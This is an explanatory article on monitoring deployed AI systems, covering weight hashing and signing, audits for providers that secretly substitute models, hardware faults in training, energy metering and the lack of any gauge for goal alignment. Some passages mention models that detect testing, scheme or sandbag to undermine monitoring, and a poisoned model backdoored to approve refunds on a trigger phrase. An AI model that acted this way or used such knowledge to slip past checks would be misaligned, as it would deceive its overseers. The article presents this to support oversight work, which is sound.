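# Monitoring an AI system's integrity, energy use and goal alignment: what the metrics can measure and where they fail

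## What does it mean to monitor an AI system's health?

Monitoring an AI system's health means taking measurements while it runs and using them to judge whether it is still in the condition its operators want. Operators mostly ask whether the system is intact, uses energy and other resources as expected, and pursues the goals people gave it.

A company might run an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as booking travel or editing code and chooses its own steps. The operator's screen shows three readings. A check comparing the agent's model with the approved copy returns "match", a meter puts the servers' power draw at 6.2 kilowatts, and an alignment score stands at 0.94. Only the power figure comes from a physical instrument, although all three look alike on the screen. The match comes from an exact comparison of two files. The alignment score depends on a series of human choices.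 Someone picked test situations, a person or another AI model graded what the agent did in them, and a formula turned the grades into one number.

Such readings are still needed when a system has been tested before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that developers run most pre-release tests in controlled settings, that a model can behave differently on two runs of the same input, and that some models have detected when they were being tested.

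### The parts of the system that the readings refer to

The model inside the agent is a very long calculation defined by its weights, which are learned numbers. The weights stay fixed while the agent works unless someone changes them, so an operator can check them against an approved copy. This check doesn't work for the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, because they differ from one request to the next.

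Training sets a model's weights. In the simplest form of training, a program shows the model an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a reward. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes the general setting, in which an agent in some state picks an available action that moves it to another state and earns it a number, the reward. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the sum of future rewards, with distant rewards counting for less. The goals of a trained system need investigation because people write only the reward, and training produces the policy.

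Telemetry is the measurements that hardware or software records automatically while it runs, such as power (here, 6.2 kilowatts), temperature, memory use and error counts.

### Essential variables

The idea that a few internal quantities can define a machine's health is older than machine learning. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) traces it to W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Ashby wanted a definition of survival that did not depend on what a thing is made of. He proposed that every organism has some essential variables (body temperature, blood glucose and blood pressure are standard examples) and that it survives as long as all of them stay within certain bounds. Hair length is not an essential variable, because changing it does not threaten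 survival. Homeostasis is the active process of restoring an essential variable after a disturbance. Aerospace engineers developed a similar approach called system health management, which looks for metal fatigue, deformation and faults in a craft before they end the mission.

Robotics researchers took the biology more literally, treating a shortage of energy like hunger and damage to the body like pain. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, surveyed 52 papers and found that energy and body integrity were among the variables designers most often chose to regulate. One early robot in the survey had a pain variable that rose with each collision and a temperature variable that rose with heavy motor use.

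*Hedonic quality or reward?* (Lewis and Cañamero, 2016) describes a small humanoid robot with two essential variables, energy and hydration, each with permitted limits of 0 and 100. Both deficits grew by 0.1 every quarter of a second. A robot that started with deficits of 20 would reach the limit and "die" after 3 minutes and 20 seconds unless it found both "food" and "drink", which were coloured plastic balls. Each bite reduced a deficit by 10 points, the amount it grew in 25 seconds. The designers knew exactly what "energy" meant because they had invented it as a number in the robot's program, with no connection to the charge in its battery.

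*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats integrity as the continued avoidance of states that irreversibly damage an agent's capacity to act or learn. An operator has a stricter requirement that the system be the approved one, unaltered, and carry out its computations correctly. An agent whose weights an intruder has edited may go on acting and learning for years, so it could meet the paper's definition without meeting the operator's.

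### Cost outside the permitted range

Homeostatic designs turn the bounds into arithmetic. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, gives a general form. Let $v_i$ be the current value of internal variable $i$, with a preferred range from $v_i^{\min}$ to $v_i^{\max}$. The homeostatic cost is

$$c_H = \sum_i \rho_i \, \Phi(v_i;\, v_i^{\min}, v_i^{\max}),$$

where $\Phi$ is a penalty for leaving the range and $\rho_i$ sets how much the variable matters. The simplest choice makes $\Phi$ zero inside the range and equal to the distance from the nearest limit outside it. The penalty need not be symmetrical, since too hot and too cold may carry different dangers. The agent then receives its task reward minus $\lambda c_H$, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of self-maintenance against the task.

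Suppose a robot's battery should stay between 20 and 90 percent and has fallen to 12, while a motor with a limit of 80 °C has reached 85. If temperature counts double, the penalty is 8 + 10 = 18. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the agent loses 9 points of reward, so an action worth 10 task points still leaves it one point ahead. Candia-Rivera suggests that the subtraction may prevent task success from making up for severe internal instability, but it does so only if $\lambda$ is large or the penalty climbs steeply.

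An older version uses a set point, a single ideal value, instead of a range. The agent's drive is its distance from the set point, and its reward is the amount by which an action reduces the drive. If the ideal energy level is 80, moving from 60 to 75 cuts the drive from 20 to 5 and gives a reward of 15. Laurencon and colleagues noticed that the internal state in early models changed only when the agent acted, so an agent that reached its set point could stay there indefinitely by doing nothing. In their model, the state drifts continuously, as a battery's charge does.

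In all these designs, the variable affects what the agent does next. Candia-Rivera reserves the term "interoceptive" (sensing one's own internal state) for these variables and distinguishes them from passive telemetry, which does not directly influence the agent's control. The travel-booking agent has only passive telemetry, so the operator has to make the correction if its readings drift.

### Why goal alignment has no gauge

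Energy suits this treatment because it can be measured and has a range that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Two competent people with good meters will get nearly the same figure in watts. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) stresses that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary, because the agent's ability to function depends on them. A robot with a flat battery stops, and as its charge falls, it becomes less able to reach the charger. The case is a little weaker for an agent on rented servers. The hardware sets an upper limit, but the operator bases the normal range on past use, so a reading outside that range indicates unusual use rather than failure.

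The check on the weights has no range in this sense. It has one permitted result, and a single changed number is a failure.

Goal alignment is the degree to which the goals a system pursues match those set beforehand by the people it should serve. No instrument measures it. Two agents may behave identically in every situation anyone has observed and still pursue different goals, which would lead them to act differently only in a situation that has not yet arisen. Goal alignment also has no natural scale on which to mark a range. A score of 0.94 may reflect clumsy wording in six tests out of a hundred, or six deleted customer databases. An operator can decide to act whenever the score drops below 0.90, but a drop below that limit is weak evidence of how far the agent's goals have moved.

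Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals these are. They propose that an intelligent agent should have a goal of its own, self-preservation, as living things do. This may well make a machine more robust, but it does not help the operator with the third reading, because an agent could keep its energy and body in perfect order while working towards something nobody had asked for.

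### From a recorded quantity to a decision

An operator who sees a reading change, such as power draw jumping from 6.2 to 9 kilowatts, has to make several inferences before acting on it, and each can be wrong independently of the others.

The recorded quantity is the meter reading. It can be wrong about the agent's energy use, for instance if the meter covers a rack of servers that the agent shares with another customer. The reading becomes an indicator when the operator uses it as evidence about the agent's state, in this case how much computing the agent is doing. That inference fails if the reading rises because the cooling fans sped up on a hot day, while the amount of computing stayed the same.

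The operator wants to know the target property, which is whether the agent is doing work that nobody authorised. Even a correct estimate of the amount of computing may mislead here, because a long, legitimate task also takes a lot of it. The last step is the decision to stop the agent, investigate or carry on. This decision can go wrong even when every earlier step has gone right, if nobody settled in advance how to respond to a jump in power use. A participant in one of NIST's workshops complained that the plan for handling a detected anomaly was unclear.

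Interpreting the alignment score involves the same steps, and the hardest to justify is the inference from indicator to target property. The score is a proxy, an indicator that stands in for a property nobody can measure directly. Operators can check an inference from power use by looking at what the agent was running, but they can usually check an inference about goals only against more proxies. Proxies also tend to become less reliable once people or training processes optimize for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

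### Where the readings fall in NIST's scheme

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers to find out what people monitor once an AI system is in use. Rao and colleagues sorted the results into six categories. The category definitions don't mention weights or energy, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Category | What it asks | Where the three readings fit |
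|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Wrong computations; goals, if "intended" includes them |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Energy use; failing hardware |
| Human factors | Whether outputs are good and people can understand the system | No direct fit |
| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse | Tampering with weights; deceptive pursuit of other goals |
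| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | No direct fit, though a rule may require any of the checks |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Goals, but only through their wider effects |

Energy use is easier to classify than integrity or goal alignment. Power draw belongs with the examples Rao and colleagues give of operational monitoring, which concern a model's speed on specified hardware and its downtime. Operational monitoring made up one of the smaller shares of the material in both the workshops and the papers.

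Integrity covers both security problems, such as an intruder editing the weights, and functional or operational problems, such as a chip that multiplies wrongly. In many companies, different teams would handle these two kinds of problem.

Goal alignment has no category of its own. The examples under security include whether a model tends to scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative) and whether it undermines monitoring by sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). Security is a sensible category for an agent that hides its goals from its operators, but an agent that has openly misunderstood what they want fits better under functionality, because it isn't attacking anything. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. If a company divides its monitoring among teams by these categories, each team may assume that another is responsible for goals.

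### How often an alarm is right

Many indicators use a detector that scores each case and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Four statistics describe how well the detector performs, and people often confuse them.

Recall is the share of harmful or faulty cases that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every harmful case scores above every harmless one.

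Suppose the agent handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, a precision of just under 0.9 percent. At five minutes an alarm, reviewers would need about 840 hours to find those 90 sessions. An alarm raises the chance that a session is harmful from one in 10,000 to about one in 112, which is still far too low to conclude that the session is harmful.

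The detector's precision is low because the base rate, the share of sessions that are harmful, is low. Harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so false alarms on a small fraction of them far outnumber the correct alarms. Better recall would barely help. Even if the detector caught all 100 harmful sessions, its precision would be only 1 percent. For half of the alarms to be real at the present recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009 percent, more than a hundred times lower than it is now. The same detector would do much better where harm is common. If 10,000 of the million sessions were harmful, it would catch 9,000 and raise 9,900 false alarms, for a precision of 48 percent.

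AUROC does not show any of this, because it does not depend on the base rate. If the detector in the example gives only a yes or a no, and ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.945 in both situations. An operator who is given only that figure cannot tell how many alarms will be false.

Recall is hard to measure because calculating it requires knowing how many harmful cases the detector missed. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable correct answers to check against as a barrier to monitoring systems in use. Developers therefore tend to measure recall on test cases that they have labelled themselves, and operators have to assume that real harm looks similar. Checking by hand is slow because harmful sessions are so rare. If the operator's staff read 10,000 unflagged sessions chosen at random, they would have about a nine in ten chance of finding none of the 10 harmful ones that the detector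 missed.

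## Is the system unaltered, and is it computing correctly?

The "match" on the operator's screen applies only to a file. To rely on the agent, the operator also has to know whether the system answering requests uses that file and whether the hardware computes correctly. Any of these three conditions can fail while the other two hold. An intruder can replace the weights on a server whose chips work correctly, a provider can store the approved model but answer customers with a cheaper one, and a defective chip can multiply wrongly even with the right weights.

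### Hashes and signatures

Comparing two large models number by number is slow and requires a second copy, so operators compare cryptographic hashes instead. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody has found a practical way to build a second file with the same string. An operator who has kept the approved model's string can compute the string for the files on the server and compare the two to check whether the files have changed.

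A hash does not establish where a file came from. If a developer posts a model and its hash on the same web page, an intruder who gets into the page can replace both. The developer can instead sign the model with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check this digital signature with the matching public key. The intruder can still replace the model but cannot produce a valid signature for the replacement without stealing the private key.

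*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to do this, which the Open Source Security Foundation published in June 2025. The signing program lists every file in a bundle with its hash and signs the whole list with one signature. Besides the weights, the bundle can hold configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units (tokens) that a model processes. Including these files makes sense because an intruder can change what an agent does by editing the tokenizer or a configuration file, without changing the weights.

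The foundation is working with an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, to add information about training data, model versions and hardware to the signed record. The coalition's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also aims to make such records tamper-proof. A signature on a statement about training data shows who made the statement and that nobody has edited it since, but the statement may still be false.

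The check also covers only the moment it runs. If an operator verifies a model while loading it, the check will not detect an edit that an intruder makes to the copy in memory an hour later.

### Faults that come before the signature

A hash check compares a model with a reference copy, so it cannot detect a fault that is already in the reference. *Position*, a paper on the supply chain of openly shared models, lists training on poisoned data and an attacker replacing a model with malware among the risks. Signing a model protects against the replacement but not against poisoned data.

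An attacker can poison training data by planting examples that teach the model something its developer did not intend. The travel agent's model, for example, might learn to approve any refund request that contains a certain odd phrase. The developer, unaware of this, hashes and signs the trained model. Every later check correctly returns "match", because the operator is running the exact file the developer approved. Finding the problem requires examining the training data or the model's behaviour, and a behavioural test will probably miss it unless a tester happens to include the phrase.

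Nor does an attacker have to be involved. A developer can just as easily sign a model that faulty hardware has damaged during training.

### Checking a model on someone else's servers

Many agents use a model on another company's servers through an API, an interface that lets one program use another's service. The operator receives only the model's text, so they can't check the model by hashing its files. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that providers have reasons to substitute a different model. A provider saves money by answering with a model of 70 billion weights when the customer has paid for one with 405 billion, or by using a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A provider might also reroute requests when demand is high, without meaning to cheat customers.

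Quantized copies proved very hard to detect from text alone. Earlier classifiers, trained to recognise writing style, had told different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy, and larger and smaller members of one family with about 80 percent. When Cai and colleagues tried this on four models and their quantized copies, accuracy stayed between 48 and 52 percent, about the same as guessing. Scores on standard ability tests also barely differed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent and its quantized copy scored 77.8 percent.

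Asking the model to identify itself is an equally poor check. The models Cai and colleagues questioned usually named their family and developer, but they reliably answered fewer than 5 percent of questions about technical details such as size. A provider can also instruct a model to give a false name. A provider that recognises well-known test questions can send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

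An unaltered model can fail a word-for-word comparison with a local copy, even when the randomness in text generation is switched off. Cai and colleagues made this comparison for two open models on 100 queries, and the commercial services' outputs never exactly matched those of the local copies. Differences in hardware and software change the arithmetic slightly, and one different word early in an answer can change everything after it. The probabilities that a model assigns to its words are more informative than the words themselves, but they also vary somewhat between machines, and many providers don't disclose them. As of March 2025, OpenAI disclosed probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Anthropic disclosed none.

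The auditor therefore has to allow for normal variation in an honest provider's answers, which makes it hard to detect a provider that substitutes another model for only some of them. In one statistical test that Cai and colleagues ran, a provider that sent a fifth of its answers from a quantized copy of the model was flagged no more often than an honest one.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, offer a way to deal with this. Honest providers choose different temperatures (a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words), penalties for repetition and default instructions, and these choices tend to shift all the answers together. A substitute model instead produces individual answers that look odd however the auditor sets the temperature. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and scores each answer by

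$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left( s_t(T) - H_t(T) \right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise of the answer's $t$-th token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives it at temperature $T$. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the expected value and variance of the surprise at that point. If an answer's total surprise is 62, and the model's own answers would average 40 with a standard deviation of 6, the answer's score is about 3.7.

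The auditor next picks the single temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shift caused by legitimate settings. Then the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. The limit for this count comes from running the same procedure on local answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In one setting with 200 short answers, the limit was 7, so an eighth would raise an alarm.

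Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 services that appeared honest, and the highest false-positive rate for any of them was 6.9 percent. They then mixed in answers from other models to imitate a provider that substitutes another model 10 percent of the time. With 200 requests, recall was at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request types. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing.

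The exceptions include the substitution that a provider would find easiest to hide. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer and giving long answers, recall never rose above 7 percent, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. Services that stored weights in only four bits also mostly passed when the answers were short. By contrast, a service that openly added its own instructions to every request set off the alarm in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. An alarm shows that the answers don't fit any configuration the auditor allowed for, and substitution is only one possible explanation.

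The comparison with rival methods calls for some caution because Mei and colleagues work for a company and adapted the rivals themselves. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents one rival, which also needs only one API request per question. Mei and colleagues report zero recall at 10 percent substitution for their version of it. More basically, both methods require the auditor to have a working copy of the advertised model, which an outside customer cannot get if the developer keeps the weights secret.

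### Evidence from the hardware

Hardware attestation gives the customer evidence that the provider loaded the approved model on its server. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated zone of the processor that other software on the machine cannot read or change. The processor hashes what the provider loads into the zone and signs the hash with the chip's own key. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one.

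Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a model with 8 billion weights running on one NVIDIA H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the chip produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a loss of 3 percent. A single request slowed more, from 117 tokens a second to 99. These slowdowns look tolerable for most commercial uses, and attestation is the only method here that could reliably catch a quantized copy. However, the provider has to agree to it, and somebody has to publish trustworthy hashes for the model and all the software that runs it. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's word.

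### An approved model can still run badly

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a failure that none of these identity checks was designed to detect. Between August and early September 2025, three software faults intermittently degraded answers from the company's Claude models.

One fault sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised that to 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during that period had at least one message misrouted. Another fault, a bad setting on some servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers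 to English questions.

The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A model generates text by computing a probability for each possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, but the compiler sometimes caused this method to drop the most likely one. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which unrelated operations ran before and after this step, and the same request could work once and fail the next time.

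Nothing in Anthropic's account involves altered weights, so a hash of the weights would presumably have matched throughout. Attestation might not have helped either, because Anthropic deployed the faulty software itself and would have listed it as approved.

Anthropic's own quality tests missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users noticed first, but each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so their complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company has since added tests for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use. An operator's test questions should take the same route as real requests, because a test on a separate, healthy server would have found nothing wrong.

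### Hardware that makes mistakes silently

A chip can also produce wrong results when all the software is correct. If this raises no error message, it is called silent data corruption. Its causes include manufacturing defects, ageing and radiation, and some chips fail only at certain temperatures or under heavy load. Error-correcting codes in computer memory repair most flipped bits in stored numbers, but they do not check whether a multiplication gave the right answer.

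Silent data corruption is rare on any one machine but occurs regularly when thousands of chips work together for months. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to such corruption, and that Google estimated an event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

Cloud companies look for faulty machines by running stress tests and small training jobs with known correct results, but they can do this only while no customer is using the machine. Ma and colleagues confirmed that some of the faulty servers they studied had started out healthy and failed the tests only after being used in training.

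Whether a wrong result matters depends heavily on which bit flips. Training programs often store numbers in a format called bfloat16, in which some bits hold the digits and eight hold an exponent that sets the scale. An error in the digits changes a number modestly, but flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides it by a factor that ranges from 2 for the lowest bit to $2^{128}$ for the highest. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped each bit in turn while training a small model, and only exponent bits measurably affected its final performance.

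### What the training signals reveal

The people who train a model watch its loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and its gradient norm. The gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change each weight needs, and its norm measures the gradient's overall size. Some teams also track attention logits, the scores that determine how strongly each word in the input influences the processing of another. Recording all three takes little compute. They indicate whether training is going well, but it is difficult to infer from them that the hardware is sound.

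Ma and colleagues had a rare chance to study real faults because a cloud company lent them 15 servers that had failed its tests. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on the same data on both, using software that fixed the order of every operation. Any two healthy servers gave identical results under these conditions, so every difference within a pair came from the fault.

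During training from scratch, the loss on each faulty server stayed nearly identical to the loss on its healthy partner, while the weights of the two models steadily diverged. On one server, the weights showed no drift for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly. Another server kept producing errors in its calculations and gradients with no visible effect on the loss. Monitoring the gradient norm would have been little better, since the gradient error at any single step was at most 5.1 percent of the true gradient's size.

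Drifting weights do not necessarily mean a worse model. The weights drifted at similar rates on most servers, although some servers made errors millions of times more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that a hardware error shifts training onto a slightly different path, and that ordinary training then widens the gap between the faulty and healthy servers' models. Their tests of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular task, support this. Models from most of the faulty servers gave different answers from the healthy server's model no more often than a model trained on the same data in a different order.

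On one server the outcome was far worse. The loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a set of reading questions, and the finished model answered none of them correctly, compared with 91 percent for the healthy server's model. Two other servers had similar jumps in the middle of training and recovered. The server that failed produced normal models on other tasks. Its owner could have hashed and signed the useless model without any check failing, but the loss curve would have revealed the problem.

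Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits during matrix multiplications on a single chip while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, and tracked the effects on training. Most faults in the forward pass, in which the model processes an example, did little lasting harm and caused at most a brief jump in the loss. Faults in the backward pass, in which the program computes the gradient, could raise the gradient norm from its usual value of about 2 to anywhere between 100 and $10^{19}$, and in some runs to infinity.

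Training programs commonly shrink any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit by multiplying it by the limit divided by the norm. When the norm is infinite, the result is zero, and the whole step's work is lost. In a large training run where thousands of chips combine their gradients, one bad chip could in principle waste a step for all of them.

A jump in the loss or the gradient norm does not prove that hardware is at fault, because both also jump during healthy training, sometimes because of an awkward batch of data. Altenbernd and colleagues consider a sudden jump in the attention logits much stronger evidence, since these normally change smoothly from step to step. In their experiment, the largest logits reached $3 \times 10^{20}$. But the logits jumped only when the fault hit one particular matrix-multiplication routine of the 15 they tested, so steady logits are little evidence that the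 other 14 are computing correctly.

They address the ambiguity by repeating the suspicious step. On healthy hardware the same data and weights should give the same result, so a different result points to a fault. They flag a step when the size of the weight updates jumps unusually, taking the gradient norm into account, and recommend reading this signal alongside temperature, chip utilization and power draw. The method added about 1 percent to training time. On the smallest model, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating flagged steps brought it back to 3.50. However, they switched the fault off during the repeat, whereas a real defect might persist.

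### How many faults a detector catches

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for faults inside the model's calculations instead of waiting for them to affect the loss. They first corrupted different parts of two small models to see which errors last. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers from which a model computes its attention logits, did the most lasting damage but barely changed the loss at the time. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused larger jumps in the loss, which faded as training went on. An engineer who watches only for such jumps will therefore notice many of the less harmful faults but miss the most harmful ones.

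TrainSDC therefore calculates the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results, much as an operator compares hashes. For the rest of the forward pass, it uses a check that needs less computation. Several chips train copies of the same model on different data, and the detector measures how much the numbers grow or shrink as they pass through certain layers on each chip. If one chip differs sharply from the others, the detector raises an alarm and the program repeats the step before changing any weights.

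Xia and colleagues tested the detector on two models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained from random weights on six chips. Each simulated fault flipped four random bits in each of 10, 1,000 or 100,000 values. They simulated 403 faults of each size in each model's forward pass.

| Values corrupted by each fault | Recall, Llama 3.2-1B | Recall, Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% (175 of 403) | 41% (165 of 403) |
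| 1,000 | 84% (338 of 403) | 69% (279 of 403) |
| 100,000 | 86% (348 of 403) | 78% (316 of 403) |
| All sizes | 71% (861 of 1,209) | 63% (760 of 1,209) |

The overall figures depend on the mix of fault sizes. The experimenters tested equal numbers of each size, but nobody knows the real mix. If nine in ten faults corrupted 10 values and the rest corrupted 100,000, recall on Llama would be about 48 percent. The detector caught every fault that directly hit the queries and keys, and it missed faults most often in the attention calculation that follows them.

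In 814 fault-free steps on each model, the detector raised one false alarm on Llama and none on Qwen, or one in 1,628 steps. At that rate, a million steps would produce about 614 false alarms. This estimate is extremely rough because it rests on a single alarm. If the steps are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 16 to 3,400 false alarms per million steps. Even the upper figure would be acceptable, because after a false alarm the system only has to repeat one step, and no human has to review it. A detector that called an engineer for every alarm would need a much lower rate.

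Recall also doesn't fully measure how well the protection works. The faults that corrupted 10 values seriously harmed an unprotected Llama model, but the protected model finished training about as well as one trained without faults, even though the detector missed more than half of these faults in the forward pass. Most of the benefit came from scaling the loss, which does not detect faults. Xia and colleagues multiply the loss by $2^{15}$ before the backward pass and undo the multiplication before updating the weights. This moves the gradients into a range where a flipped exponent bit usually makes a number smaller, and a gradient value that is too small does far less damage than one that is thousands of times too large. The recall figures exclude faults in the backward pass. The complete protection added 1.7 percent to training time on Llama and 6.8 percent on Qwen.

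All these faults were simulated and temporary. A chip with a permanent defect may give the same wrong answer when the calculation is repeated, so comparing the two results would not reveal the error. Ma and colleagues found that checksums built into matrix multiplication did not reliably catch the faults on their real servers. They suggest giving a second machine the same inputs as one of the machines in the training run and comparing the gradients. A single spare could check a different machine at each step, but this would miss a fault that appears only briefly between a machine's checks.

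## What does energy use measure, and what makes it change?

The power figure on the operator's screen is the rate at which the servers use energy, and energy is the total over a period. One watt is one joule per second, so a watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules. Servers that draw 6.2 kilowatts for an hour use 6.2 kilowatt-hours. A slow chip can draw less power than a fast one and still use more energy on the same task, because it takes longer. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 studies and found that some used "power" and "energy" interchangeably.

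### What a meter includes

Most readings come from sensors built into GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that run most large AI models. A program samples their power at regular intervals and adds it up over time to get the energy. Intel processors also report the energy that they and their memory use, a controller inside the server reports the whole machine's power, and a metered power strip covers a rack. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined such readings in *TokenPowerBench* and found that GPUs typically account for over 60 percent of the energy, so a GPU reading alone can miss more than a third.

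The GPU sensors also have faults. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's software typically returned only averaged power until an update in May 2023 added instantaneous readings, and that the sensors sample slowly. Researchers measuring a short calculation have had to stretch it to many times its normal length to collect enough samples. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) reports tests of NVIDIA's sensor against an external meter on more than 70 GPUs and proposes a standard procedure for using the sensor. Longer runs help with slow sampling, but they don't correct a sensor that always reads a few percent too high. Finding that error requires a second meter, and only 6 of the 123 studies in Masthan Ali and colleagues' review used an external one. The review counts the other 117 as relying on software alone, although 63 of the 123 studies named no measuring tool.

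A comparison of two machines' energy efficiency can reverse depending on which components the meter covers. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) compares the same models running on a small desktop computer, the GB10, and on a workstation GPU. The GB10 used 39 percent less energy than the workstation GPU when the measurement covered only its graphics processor, but 3 percent more when it covered the whole chip package, including memory and ordinary processor cores. The package figure is arguably fairer, since the workstation GPU's sensor also includes that card's memory.

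Google used a much wider measurement boundary in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). The median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. Of this, 0.14 Wh went to the AI chips, 0.06 Wh to the servers' processors and memory, 0.02 Wh to machines kept idle in reserve, and 0.02 Wh to data-centre overhead such as cooling. A narrower method already in use gave 0.10 Wh, which is less than the chips' share in the full count, so the two methods must differ in more than which components they count.

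### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

Running a trained model, called inference, has two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and for every new token the chip must fetch the weights and the stored results from memory again. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one set of layers of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the chip did about 95 arithmetic operations for each byte it fetched during prefill, and about 8 during decode. The chip spends much of the decode phase waiting for data, and it draws power while it waits.

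Wang and colleagues, who published their measurements in December 2025, took energy readings from the sensor of a single NVIDIA A100 every tenth of a second and subtracted the power the chip draws when idle. Their figures therefore cover the chip alone, above its idle level. When they held the answer at 256 tokens and lengthened the prompt from 16 tokens to 2,048, the energy stayed at about 440 joules, within 2 percent. When they held the prompt fixed and varied the answer, the energy followed a nearly perfect straight line:

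$$E = 1.72 \, L_{\text{out}} - 6.48,$$

where $E$ is in joules and $L_{\text{out}}$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Each extra token cost about 1.72 joules. Wang and colleagues read the small constant as further evidence that prefill costs little, but a negative number cannot be the cost of anything, and the flat result for longer prompts is the better evidence.

That result only covers prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens. Niu and colleagues tested longer ones and found that, on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, lengthening the prompt from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled the energy per token. Generating text uses most of the energy in ordinary conversation, but an agent that reads a long contract and replies "yes" uses most of its energy on reading.

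### Tokens, energy per token and overhead

A simple product separates the reasons why energy use changes:

$$\text{energy per request} = \text{tokens generated} \times \text{energy per token} \times \text{facility overhead}.$$

Facility overhead is the data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment, so a value of 1.1 means that cooling and other losses add 10 percent. The formula works as written if the energy per token covers the whole server. If the energy per token is measured by GPU sensors, the last factor also has to cover other processors, memory and idle machines, and in Google's count it rises to about 1.7.

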